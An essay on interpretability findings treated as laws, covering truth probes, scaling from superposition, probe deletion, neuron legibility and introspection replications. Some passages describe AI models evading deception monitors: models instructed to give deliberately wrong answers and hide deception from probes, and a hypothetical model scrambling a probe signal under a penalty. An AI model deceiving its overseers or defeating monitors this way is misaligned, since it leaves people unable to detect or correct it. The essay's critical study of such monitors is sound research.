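The written-out version of the truth-probe law already specifies the probe, the dataset and the tolerance. A registration must also list the models to be tested and the result predicted by a rival view, the obvious one being that only most models pass. In Vicidomini's table, the linear probe passed in 11 of the 13 models with more than a billion parameters. If new models passed independently at that rate, the chance of all of them passing would be 22% for nine models and 5% for 18, so the registration below uses 18.

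| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Law | The written-out version, with its scope, its threshold of 0.80 and its definition of a counterexample unchanged |
| Reason for the threshold | The intended monitor can tolerate ranking a false statement above a true one at most one time in five |
| Models | The first qualifying release from each of 18 developers after the registration date, in the smallest size within scope, skipping models distilled from one already tested |
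| Public files | All statements, splits, prompts and code, with a dated digital fingerprint |
| Checks before registration | The code reproduces a published score on an old model, and a classifier that sees only the text stays below 0.60 |
| Check on each new model | AUROC is 0.5 at the embeddings of the final full stop; otherwise the team repairs the code before looking at any other layer |
| Excuses ruled out | Low factual knowledge, an unusual pattern across layers, or an unfamiliar developer |
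| End of the test | A confirmed counterexample, 18 passes, or two years; with fewer than 18 passes, the team reports the number and makes no claim that the law passed |
| Changes to the plan | The team dates and explains each one and also reports the result under the original plan |

If a model's results contradict the prediction, the team can propose a narrower law that excludes that model. The team would need to register the narrower law separately, and only models released after that registration could test it.

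## Which changes a regularity survives, and why

If the truth probe passed in all 18 newly released models, we still wouldn't know what its score depends on. Nearly all of them would probably be transformers trained to predict web text, and the score might drop in a model built differently. Woodward's test of invariance is to change one thing and see whether the relation still holds, which for neural networks usually means training new models.

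Comparing released models is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B are about the same size, but they differ in training data, tokeniser, depth, number of heads and training recipe, any of which could explain a difference in their scores. To control for these, researchers train the models themselves and change only one factor, such as the architecture. They also need to train each version with several seeds, because two runs of the same design differ too. When Wang and colleagues matched features between Pythia and Mamba, changing the seed reduced the match more than changing the architecture did. Training models this way is expensive, so few research groups can do it with more than small models.

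### Three architectures trained on the same text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 models, using six seeds for each of three architectures: Pythia's transformer design, the state-space model Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. All the models had the same tokeniser, and the three architectures received the same sequences of text at the same steps. The team saved each model 73 times during training, for a total of 1,314 checkpoints.

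At every checkpoint they recorded the probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words, in sentences that none of the models had trained on. They compared these probabilities with counts from the training text. A word's unigram probability is its frequency, and its 5-gram probability is how often it follows the four words before it.

All three architectures went through the same phases. Their predictions first moved towards plain word frequency, then away from it and towards the frequencies of longer sequences, and finally the balance settled. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the models' log-probabilities for the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher across architectures and seeds. The phases came in the same order in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which had learned from a different dataset, and in two sizes of GPT-2.

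The timing of the phases was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 entered them later. So a candidate law about the order of the phases survives these changes, but a law giving the step at which each phase begins would need separate constants for each family.

Changing the architecture changes many things at once, since a Mamba model has no attention heads and arranges its layers differently. This matters little when a relation survives, because it has then survived all of those changes. If the phases had come in a different order in Mamba, though, we couldn't have told from the experiment which difference was responsible.

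In the largest Pythia models, a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to its context together explain up to 98% of the variation in predictions at their peak. Later in training, this share falls towards half as these models begin to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The experiment can't show whether large Mamba or RWKV models would change in the same way, because the ones tested have at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about two billion tokens.

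Michaelov and colleagues suggest that training models to predict the next word may be the decisive cause of the phases. That is plausible, but every model in the study was trained on this task. Testing the suggestion would require training the same architectures on a different task, such as filling in missing words in the middle of a sentence. The study also measured only the models' predictions, so it doesn't show whether the three architectures make them with similar internal parts.

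### A signal that some models lose

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reports a regularity that breaks under a much smaller change. A linear probe on the middle layers of a language model can often estimate how badly the model is predicting the next token, which could help to catch errors. But the model's output probabilities already provide some of this information. For example, if the most likely next token has a probability of only 0.2, the prediction is clearly uncertain. The probe's score is useful only for what it adds to the output probabilities.

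The measure is a partial correlation. For each token, $s$ is the probe's score and $\ell$ is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The controls $c$ are the highest probability the model gave to any token, which serves as its confidence, and the length of the activation vector. Carmichael converts all of these to ranks, uses linear regression to predict $s$ and $\ell$ from the controls, and correlates what the regressions leave unexplained:

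$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(s - \hat{s}(c),\; \ell - \hat{\ell}(c)\right)$$

After controlling for the model's confidence, a probe that only repeats that confidence scores near 0, however well it predicts errors. In the smallest GPT-2, the control reduces the correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, it removes 60.3% of the original correlation on average, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. Because this share varies so much, two models with equal raw correlations can differ widely in how much their probes add beyond confidence.

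How much remains also depends on how thoroughly the output is controlled for. For GPT-2, the value falls from 0.289 to 0.211 when a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are is added to the controls, and to 0.140 when the controls instead include a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer. Anyone proposing a law about "information beyond the output" would have to specify which summary of the output they mean.

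The Pythia models provide the most controlled comparison because they share a tokeniser, a type of optimiser and, apart from one deduplicated version, their training data.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
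| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-1.4B, deduplicated data | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and the other six score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size can't explain the gap, because Pythia-1B lies between the low-scoring models in size and scores 0.246. A poor choice of layer can't explain it either, because the low-scoring models stay near 0.10 at every depth. More flexible probes raise their scores only slightly.

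It is less certain that the configuration causes the drop. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of depth from that of head count. The learning rate and batch size also change with model size.

Carmichael's permutation test gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036, because the 410M and 1.4B models have the largest gap from the rest among the 28 possible pairs of the eight sizes. But the two lowest scores always produce the largest gap, so this p-value is valid only if someone had a reason to single out these two models before seeing the scores. An alternative is to calculate the probability that the two lowest scores would, by chance, belong to models with the same number of layers and heads. Two of the 28 pairs match in this way (the other is 2.8B and 6.9B), so the probability is 7%. The low score of the deduplicated run adds some support, although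 that run nearly repeats the 1.4B one.

Each score is an average over seven seeds of the probe, all trained on the same model weights. Retraining the probe shows how stable the reading is for those weights, but does not show what another training run of the model would have produced. This is fairly easy to test, because the nine further seeds of Pythia-410M that Trott used are public. If all nine score near 0.10, the configuration or something tied to it is probably responsible. If they scatter between 0.1 and 0.4, the original run may just have been unlucky.

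We should expect some scatter because the signal comes and goes during training. After 256 steps, Pythia-1B scores 0.315 and Pythia-1.4B scores 0.297. Both fall below 0.15 around step 16,000. Pythia-1B recovers by step 32,000 and ends at 0.246. Pythia-1.4B recovers at step 64,000, loses the signal again and ends at 0.106 after 143,000 steps. The 24-layer design can therefore show the signal, and a comparison at a different step could have shown a smaller gap or none.

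### A refuted law or a missing variable

Suppose someone proposed that every fully trained transformer language model has some layer with a partial correlation of at least 0.2. Pythia-410M is a counterexample. It is harder to decide whether to give up the law or add a condition that explains the exception.

Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain why Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a deviation in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and explaining the orbit required a new theory of gravity. Both proposals reconciled the orbits with Newton's theory on paper, but only Neptune could be observed independently of the anomaly it explained.

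Other model families don't support the obvious condition for the probe, which is the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads. GPT-2 Medium has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-410M, and the same width of 1,024, but Carmichael reports scores between 0.29 and 0.30 for all four sizes of GPT-2. Scores also differ among three models with 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096: Mistral 7B scores 0.313, Pythia-6.9B 0.240 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.093. Layers, heads and width alone therefore don't account for the score.

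Carmichael accepts this and limits the causal claim to models with the same training recipe, adding that the signal disappears at different configurations under different recipes. The title's claim that architecture "determines" the outcome is therefore too strong. The models are all transformers that differ in configuration, and the effect of configuration depends on the rest of the recipe.

The results refute the universal law and suggest that some feature of training matters, but they don't identify the feature. To identify it, someone would have to train models that each differ from Pythia-410M in one respect, such as 16 layers and 16 heads, or 24 layers and 8 heads, using several seeds of each. A new version of the law would deserve confidence if it correctly predicted which of these models lose the signal.

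This signal may be fragile because training does not favor preserving it. Pythia-1.4B predicts text better than Pythia-1B despite having lost most of the signal, so a model can improve at its task without keeping this information in a readable form. The phases that Michaelov and colleagues found are much more closely tied to the task, because word frequencies and common sequences directly help a model predict the next word. This may be why the phases survived a change of architecture, while Carmichael's signal did not survive a change in layers and heads.

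Losing the signal may have modest practical consequences. Suppose the GPT-2 probe and a confidence monitor each flag the 20% of tokens with the worst scores, and every token with a loss above the median counts as an error. Errors that the probe catches and the monitor misses then make up 14.9% of all errors. Flagging tokens at random instead of using the probe would give 13.0%. The signal also doesn't track truth. On fluent falsehoods from the benchmark TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC in three models was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556, where 0.5 is chance.

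### What a derivation adds

Controlled experiments test a regularity only against the changes researchers make. A derivation can also cover untested changes, because it shows which assumptions the regularity follows from. The regularity should survive any change that leaves those assumptions true and may fail when one of them becomes false. A derivation can also determine a constant that researchers would otherwise fit to data.

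*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an account of this kind for one of the best-known regularities in the field, the fall of a language model's loss as a power law in its size. The account concerns loss rather than a probe score, but it is an example of a derived curve law.

They start from superposition. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. The model can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, but then reading one feature picks up some of the others.

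The team studied this in a small artificial network that compresses a list of $n$ features into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs the list from them. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and the loss is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed lists. A setting in the training rule controls whether the network drops rare features or gives every feature a direction, so the team could vary the overlap and the feature frequencies independently.

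If the network keeps only the most common features, which the team calls weak superposition, the loss comes from the features it drops and depends on their frequencies. When the frequency $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls with width $m$ roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Doubling the width removes 13% of the loss if $\alpha$ is 1.2 and 29% if it is 1.5. If the frequencies follow another kind of curve, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

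If the network represents every feature (strong superposition), the loss comes from overlap instead, and the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose only feature $j$ is active. The network stores it along the direction $W_j$. Reading feature $i$ along $W_i$ should give zero but gives an amount proportional to the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$. The squared error is therefore proportional to $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$.
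2. All the directions have length close to 1. Choose coordinates so that $W_j$ points along the first axis. The squared overlap is then the square of the first coordinate of $W_i$. The squares of all $m$ coordinates of $W_i$ add up to 1, so if the directions are spread evenly, each square averages $1/m$.
3. The loss is therefore proportional to $1/m$, and doubling the width halves it.

A cleverer arrangement of the directions can't improve on this much. For $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, a theorem says that the largest overlap is at least

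$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

With 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, $\kappa^2$ is 0.00098, just below $1/m$. The feature frequencies don't appear in this formula, and in the artificial network the exponent stayed near 1 for three very different frequency curves. Changing the average number of active features scaled the loss but didn't change the exponent. A list of measurements from released models can't show this kind of invariance.

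The formula also shows where the law should stop. When $m$ reaches $\nu$, there is room for every direction at right angles to the rest, and $\kappa$ is zero. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the power law to break down once a model is as wide as its vocabulary is large. Very uneven frequencies should change the exponent as well. In the artificial network it was close to

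$$\max\{1,\; 2(\alpha-1)\}$$

so for $\alpha = 2$, doubling the width should cut the loss to a quarter. Token frequencies in ordinary text have an $\alpha$ of about 1, well within the range where the exponent should be 1.

### From the artificial network to real ones

To apply the result to language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token as one feature. They assume that real models represent all their tokens, that small overlaps affect a language model's loss in much the same way as they affect squared error, and that the part of the loss that shrinks with size comes mostly from representing many tokens in too few dimensions. They checked the first assumption in the output matrices of four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The matrices give every token a direction, and the average squared overlap between these directions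 falls roughly as $1/m$.

They then fitted the models' losses to

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the loss that no increase in width would remove, such as the uncertainty in language itself. The exponent $\alpha_m$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, the published exponent for the number of parameters is 0.35. Since the number of parameters in these models grows as about the 2.52 power of width, the exponent for width is $0.35 \times 2.52$, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

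An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width leaves 53% of the reducible loss, where the theory predicts 50%. This difference is small for planning a larger model but matters more for testing the theory, because 0.91 is more than twice the stated margin away from the predicted exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues call the exponent close to 1 without having stated how close it needed to be. The fit also lets the loss floor $L_0$ differ between families and test datasets, and small changes in the estimated floor can shift an exponent noticeably.

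The overlaps are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, and nearly any well-spread set of token directions would too. The exponent could also have another cause. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many parameters do the same job with independent errors, and averaging over those errors also makes the loss fall as $1/m$. They argue that this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity, and they don't see language models that way.

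The largest gap concerns depth. The artificial network has no transformer layers, but developers usually make real models deeper as they make them wider. The curve fitted to real models therefore mixes the two effects. Liu and colleagues argue that if developers balance depth and width well, the loss due to each should shrink at a similar rate. They say they don't know how loss depends on depth, and they expect the pattern to change above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers. Training several widths at one fixed depth would test the width law much more directly than measuring another released model family.

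The derivation is also not a complete proof. The team did not solve the artificial network mathematically, and the rule with $2(\alpha-1)$ is a pattern they observed but explained only at its two extremes. They forced strong superposition with a special training rule and don't know why language models reach it without one. Even so, their law is better grounded than the Titius–Bode rule was, because it comes with reasons for its exponent and conditions under which it should fail. The truth-probe law has neither, since no argument derives an AUROC of 0.8 from a network's design or training.

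### Equal scores from different mechanisms

A derivation like this also explains why some differences between models don't matter. Overlap depends on the width and the number of features, whatever the features are. Without such an explanation, models whose scores follow the same regularity may rely on different mechanisms, which will respond differently to the next change.

Networks can behave identically without sharing a mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to say whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find how many of a network's six hidden units carry the answer, the researchers ran the network on two inputs, copied the values of some units from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run's output changed to match the first's. The smallest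 set of units that produced a match more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They found similar differences in language models. One task, which Xu also used, is to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once in it. By this test, the original GPT-2 small needs three attention heads for the task, while five models with the same architecture and different seeds need two each, although all six are at least 98.9% accurate. Three instruction-trained models from one family recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, and those with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three.

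Some of this variation comes from the threshold. If the best pair of heads succeeds 94% of the time, the circuit has two heads at a threshold of 90% and at least three at 95%. At 95%, the models that differ only in seed no longer have circuits of the same size, and in one of them the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Circuits with two and three heads could also carry out the same algorithm, since the count doesn't show what the heads do. Xu's finding that models rely on different kinds of heads is better evidence of different mechanisms, though it covers only three models.

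Equal probe scores can be uninformative. To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion doesn't remove the information. In small transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks trained on formal tasks, a new probe fitted after the deletion was about as accurate as the old one. In a Mamba model that tracked whether a sequence had an odd number of ones, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it.

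Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until no probe did better than chance or the budget ran out. On this odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had barely reduced the models' accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed most of the above-chance accuracy in most models, while deleting the same number of random directions barely reduced it. So the models did depend on information that would have appeared unused in the standard test.

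The Mamba models were the exception, losing an average of 46% of their accuracy above chance across four seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 points. In one of the four seeds, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model still solved the task as well as before, so it didn't need what the probe could read. The information may survive in a form that no weighted sum can read.

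The layer where a probe is most accurate is not always the layer where deleting its direction does the most damage. In a version of Pythia-160M that Jiang trained further to track nested brackets, the first was layer 11 and the second was layer 7. The two layers also differed in Mamba-130M and Pythia-410M. A law about the depth at which a property is most readable could therefore hold without identifying where the model uses that property.

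None of this refutes the truth-probe law, which doesn't require models to share a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for the level of description at which a result stays the same across seeds and model sizes. Models may use different heads to carry out the same algorithm, or may get the same score with different algorithms.

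But different mechanisms limit what the law can predict. A truth probe might reach 0.85 in two models, even though later layers use the information to choose an answer in the first model and don't use it in the second, where it is only a by-product. Suppose a developer tries to make both models more honest by training them further with a penalty whenever the probe detects a false statement. The second model can avoid the penalty by scrambling the signal without performing worse. Scrambling is more likely to hurt the first model's performance, so its probe may keep working for longer.

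The original law gives the same prediction for both models because it uses only their scores. Anyone relying on it under a new training method should first run Jiang's repeated deletion on several seeds to measure how much performance each model loses along with the signal.

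## What is risked by calling a regularity a law

A developer who regards the truth-probe result as a law has little reason to spend the time and computing power that Jiang's repeated deletion takes. Calling a result a law can change which checks people run and which models they trust the result in.

### How the word can mislead

The easiest mistake is to leave out the scope of the finding. "A linear probe reads truth fairly well in most of 14 transformers with up to about three billion parameters" is awkward to repeat, so people shorten it to "language models represent truth linearly". Readers expect a law to apply everywhere, so they are unlikely to ask which models were tested.

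People who believe in a law also tend to blame exceptions on the measurement. Sometimes they are right. Yen could point to faulty code that caused part of the apparent difference between Mistral-7B and Qwen. But when Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their power law for evaluation awareness, they suspected memorisation and had not checked for it. Anyone who excuses an exception needs evidence of a measurement fault that would still matter if the score had fit the law.

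Researchers may also stop testing a result that seems established. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread across several unrelated dog neurons, and they took this as a case of superposition. Cammarata, one of the coauthors, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he writes that nothing in the network reads the supposed combination. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no second one in print.

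Other evidence supports superposition, such as the overlapping token directions that Liu and colleagues measured. But much of the field had moved on from asking whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons to asking how to undo it. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer, quotes Olah as calling superposition "primarily an engineering problem". Nobody had called it a law, and in 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, described it as only "one hypothesised cause". Cautious wording therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers will keep testing a claim.

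### A safety check applied to a closed model

The most dangerous mistake is to rely on a result in models unlike those in the sample. Suppose researchers find that a probe for deceptive answers works on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and they call this a law. A company then installs the same kind of probe, with the published cut-off, on a closed frontier model whose weights only its own staff can examine, and tells regulators that it monitors the model for deception.

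Even if the three families were independent random draws from all language models, the probe could pass in all three and still fail in as many as 63% of models, at the 95% upper limit. The frontier model isn't a random draw either. It is probably much larger than the models in the sample, and the company may have trained it using unpublished methods. Even if the AUROC carries over, the cut-off may not, since the best cut-off for a medical probe could change drastically with writing style alone.

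Outsiders can't run the probe on closed weights, so they would not notice a failure. The company could test the probe, but it would need examples in which it knows the model is deceiving someone. Such examples are hard to collect, which makes it tempting to cite a law instead.

A reassuring result can be stated more broadly than the evidence supports, as happened with a 2026 experiment on evading probes. The researchers told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. In some runs they also told the models to suppress any sign of deception in their activations. None of these instructions lowered the probe's performance by more than noise. The researchers concluded in their summary that current open-weight models can't evade such probes, but they had tested only two models from one family, and only with instructions in the prompt. A model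 that learned to evade probes during training might do better.

In the summary of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) keep their claim limited to open-weight models. They selected individual neurons to detect harmful text, and these generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron's number does not identify a matching neuron in another model, so only the selection method could carry over. A company that wanted to use it would have to select neurons in its own model and test them there.

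### Cammarata's evidence

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes about neurons, the units inside MLP parts, each of which has a single number as its activation. Many researchers had concluded that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate those responses. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one understandable job, from which related jobs branch off during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

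His most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. This is better evidence for the V-shape description than cats and cars alone, because it covers other images. It would be stronger still if someone chose the images before recording the neuron's response. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's report, mentions a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

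The strongest evidence also comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the new last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also found versions across a 300-fold range of sizes broadly legible. A candidate law needs this kind of controlled variation, but these results cover only one line of image networks.

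The evidence from language models is more preliminary. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early model with 307,200 neurons. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these two sides is called a pole. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He mentions similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

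### What counts as one main job

With 500 neurons, the 70% estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The definition of a job matters more. In a note to the Qwen estimate, Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation still counts, on the neuron's depth, and on what one considers a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak a response the examiner counts. Cammarata warns against relying on the number, and says he restored it because early reviewers felt lost without one.

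The older figures used different tests. The often-quoted 1.7% dates from 2023, when GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* gives much higher shares for a more lenient test. SoLU changes the function that computes each neuron's activation to encourage interpretable neurons.

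| What a neuron has to satisfy | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A short explanation captures over half of the variation in its activation | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis for what activates it | Transformer without SoLU | 35% |
| The same | Transformer with SoLU | 60% |
| It has one main meaning | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 | about 70% |
| One pole has one main job | Qwen3-32B | roughly 90% |

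GPT-2 XL's weights didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, an easier test or both. Measuring how much each contributed would require applying the same test to explanations from the old and new tools.

Whether a neuron seems to do one job or several can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same. Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That supports Cammarata's general view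 but doesn't confirm his 90%, because a neuron that does unrelated jobs on different occasions would pass their test.

### How the claim grew

Cammarata labels his essay a working hypothesis, but its title and opening summary go well beyond the audit, which estimates how many neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The subtitle reads "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", and the title sets no limit. Understanding a neuron requires knowing both what it mostly responds to, such as the Titanic, and what later layers do with its output. Understanding most neurons would still not explain how they work together, or how attention, a separate part of the network, works.

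Newspapers then compared unlike figures. Hindustan Times set the 1.7% next to the 70%, which come from the same model but different tests. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* compared the 2023 result, which it rounded to 2%, with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, though both the model and the test differed. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), from Brazil, was more careful. Published two days after the essay, it described the claim as a hypothesis that could guide research but did not show that AI systems can be fully understood or controlled.

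An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the essay "may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball warned that Cammarata "may well not be right", and said his own hope that interpretability is close to being solved depends on the essay being true. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership.

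Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata's own note supports the first objection, since the share of such neurons changes with the definition. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Even if every neuron had one main function, the neuron for pointed shapes might still play a part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with an unrelated one.

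The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, with Cammarata as a co-author), answers part of the objection about looseness by testing whether descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B make correct predictions. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easy for a neuron about Colorado, because few random passages mention Colorado, and passages about Utah would be a harder test. The team also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

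Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which is a reason to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations. But this loss is an average, so it could hide a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations. The team concludes that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, and states that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. This claim is narrower than the essay's title and much easier to test.

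Some readers also mistook the essay for a refutation of superposition in general. Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. This could be true of the residual stream even if no MLP neuron were polysemantic and each responded to a single feature. So Liu and colleagues' derivation of the width law doesn't depend on whether Cammarata is right about neurons.

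### Two claims about introspection

The word "introspection" covers both a model's control of its internal states and its ability to report them. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied both in Claude models, and two later replications reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

In the experiment on control, the model copies a sentence while following an instruction to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word. The researchers first compute a direction for the word from the model's activations when someone asks about it, then measure how closely the residual stream points in that direction during the copying. A 2026 post reports this test in 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. In every model, the instruction to think about the word raised its representation above the range for unrelated words. The post calls this control a general property of language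 models.

The 14 models belong to three lines: Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3. Tulu 3 builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and its checkpoints include successive stages of the same further training. So there are at most three independent cases, and the upper limit on the share of exceptions is again 63%. The result justifies saying that the effect occurs in three lines of transformers over a very wide range of sizes, but it doesn't show that models are aware of their own states. The researchers suspect a simpler cause, in which the instruction marks the sentence for attention to connect with the word.

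Gemma 3 appeared to be an exception, but it was reasonable to blame the measurement. The model's results were very noisy because a few entries in its residual stream are enormous. Subtracting its average activation, calculated from prompts that didn't mention any of the words, fixed this. The paper reports the results with and without the correction.

In the experiment on reporting, Lindsey added a concept's direction to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes and name the concept before its own output could give the answer away, and it had to remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Another researcher then tried the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which succeeded in none of 400 trials. Weak injections had no visible effect on what the model reported, and strong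 ones made it name the concept in otherwise nonsensical text.

The 400 failures are spread over two concepts, five strengths and two prompt formats, with 20 trials of each combination. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 14% for that combination. A true rate of 20% would produce 20 failures only about once in 87 attempts, so the result is good evidence that the 405B model doesn't match Opus at the settings tested. Finer searches over strength and tests at three other layers also produced no successes. However, the researcher used a compressed version of the model and different injection code, and tried far fewer concepts than Lindsey did.

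If neither difference caused the failure, the result refutes the claim that every instruction-trained model of this size can report injected thoughts by these criteria. The researcher also tentatively suggests that Anthropic's particular training produces the ability, but one model from one other developer can't establish that.

The two replications don't contradict each other, because a model might adjust an internal state on instruction without being able to report one. Comparing them is useful because Tulu 3 and the 405B model are both based on Llama 3.1. Models in that family can show control, even though the largest one failed at reporting. But the two models differ in size and later training, so a clean comparison would run both experiments on the same checkpoint.

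### The case for a bold name

Karl Popper argued that science advances through bold conjectures, because a claim that rules out more is easier to refute. A claim limited to Qwen3-32B gives someone with a Llama model no reason to test it. Chaudhary and colleagues' power law has faults, but it led Manek to measure eleven more models. Huh and colleagues' claim of convergence prompted two critical studies and then a set of frozen predictions.

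Neurons are a less clear case. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, a narrower claim in the same direction as Cammarata's. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, published their test 39 days after Cammarata's essay, but they may have begun it earlier. In any case, a bold claim attracts tests only if other people can run them. A claim about a closed model can attract attention and money even if nobody outside the company can refute it.

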